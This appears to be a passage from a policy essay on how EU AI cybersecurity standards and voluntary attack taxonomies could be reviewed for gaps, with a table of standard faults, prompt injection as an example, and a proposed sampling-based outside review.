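| Fault in a cybersecurity standard | Chance of correction after drafting | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses a different idea of risk from the law's | Good | The Commission compares the two, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Its tests are too vague for others to repeat | Fair | The checklist covers this, but reviewers need technical skill |
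| It leaves out an attack that the law doesn't name | Poor | The standard can match the law and still have the gap |
| It sets a lenient requirement that the law permits | Poor | The Commission says it can't interfere in technical content that meets the law |
| A drafter had an undisclosed client | Very poor | The official record shows only the national body that appointed the drafter |

Prompt injection comes close to the third case. JTC 21's drafters added it to the draft although Article 15 doesn't mention it. If they had left it out, a reviewer comparing the draft with the Act could have found every category in the Act covered and approved the text.

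Late reviewers are also under pressure to approve. By the time a standard reaches the Commission, hundreds of people have worked on it for years and companies are waiting for it. If its clause on generative AI is weak, the Commission can cite it with a restriction or send it back, but both choices leave companies without a presumption of conformity for the attack that may worry them most. An interim review like the one in February 2025 is more useful because the drafters can still act on it with little rework.

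The host of a voluntary taxonomy should arrange an outside review every two years. Someone other than the host, perhaps a group of public buyers and civil society organisations, should choose the reviewer. As well as the published text, the reviewer should see a list of the members' employers and clients, the successive drafts, and above all the proposals that the editors rejected, because an attack missing from the taxonomy is most likely to be among them.

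The reviewer could read every decision that passed by a narrow margin and a random sample of the rejections. If one rejection in ten was unjustified, a sample of 20 would contain none of the unjustified ones about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). A sample of 30 would reduce that to about 4 per cent and take perhaps a few more days to read. The reviewer should also compare the taxonomy with at least one rival catalogue and ask the editors why each attack that appears only in the rival is missing from theirs.

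The host should have 60 days to correct each fault or publish its reasons for disagreeing. It could still ignore a sound review, as the Commission can ignore the Ombudsman's suggestions. Large buyers can discourage this by accepting in their contracts only editions whose host has answered its latest review.
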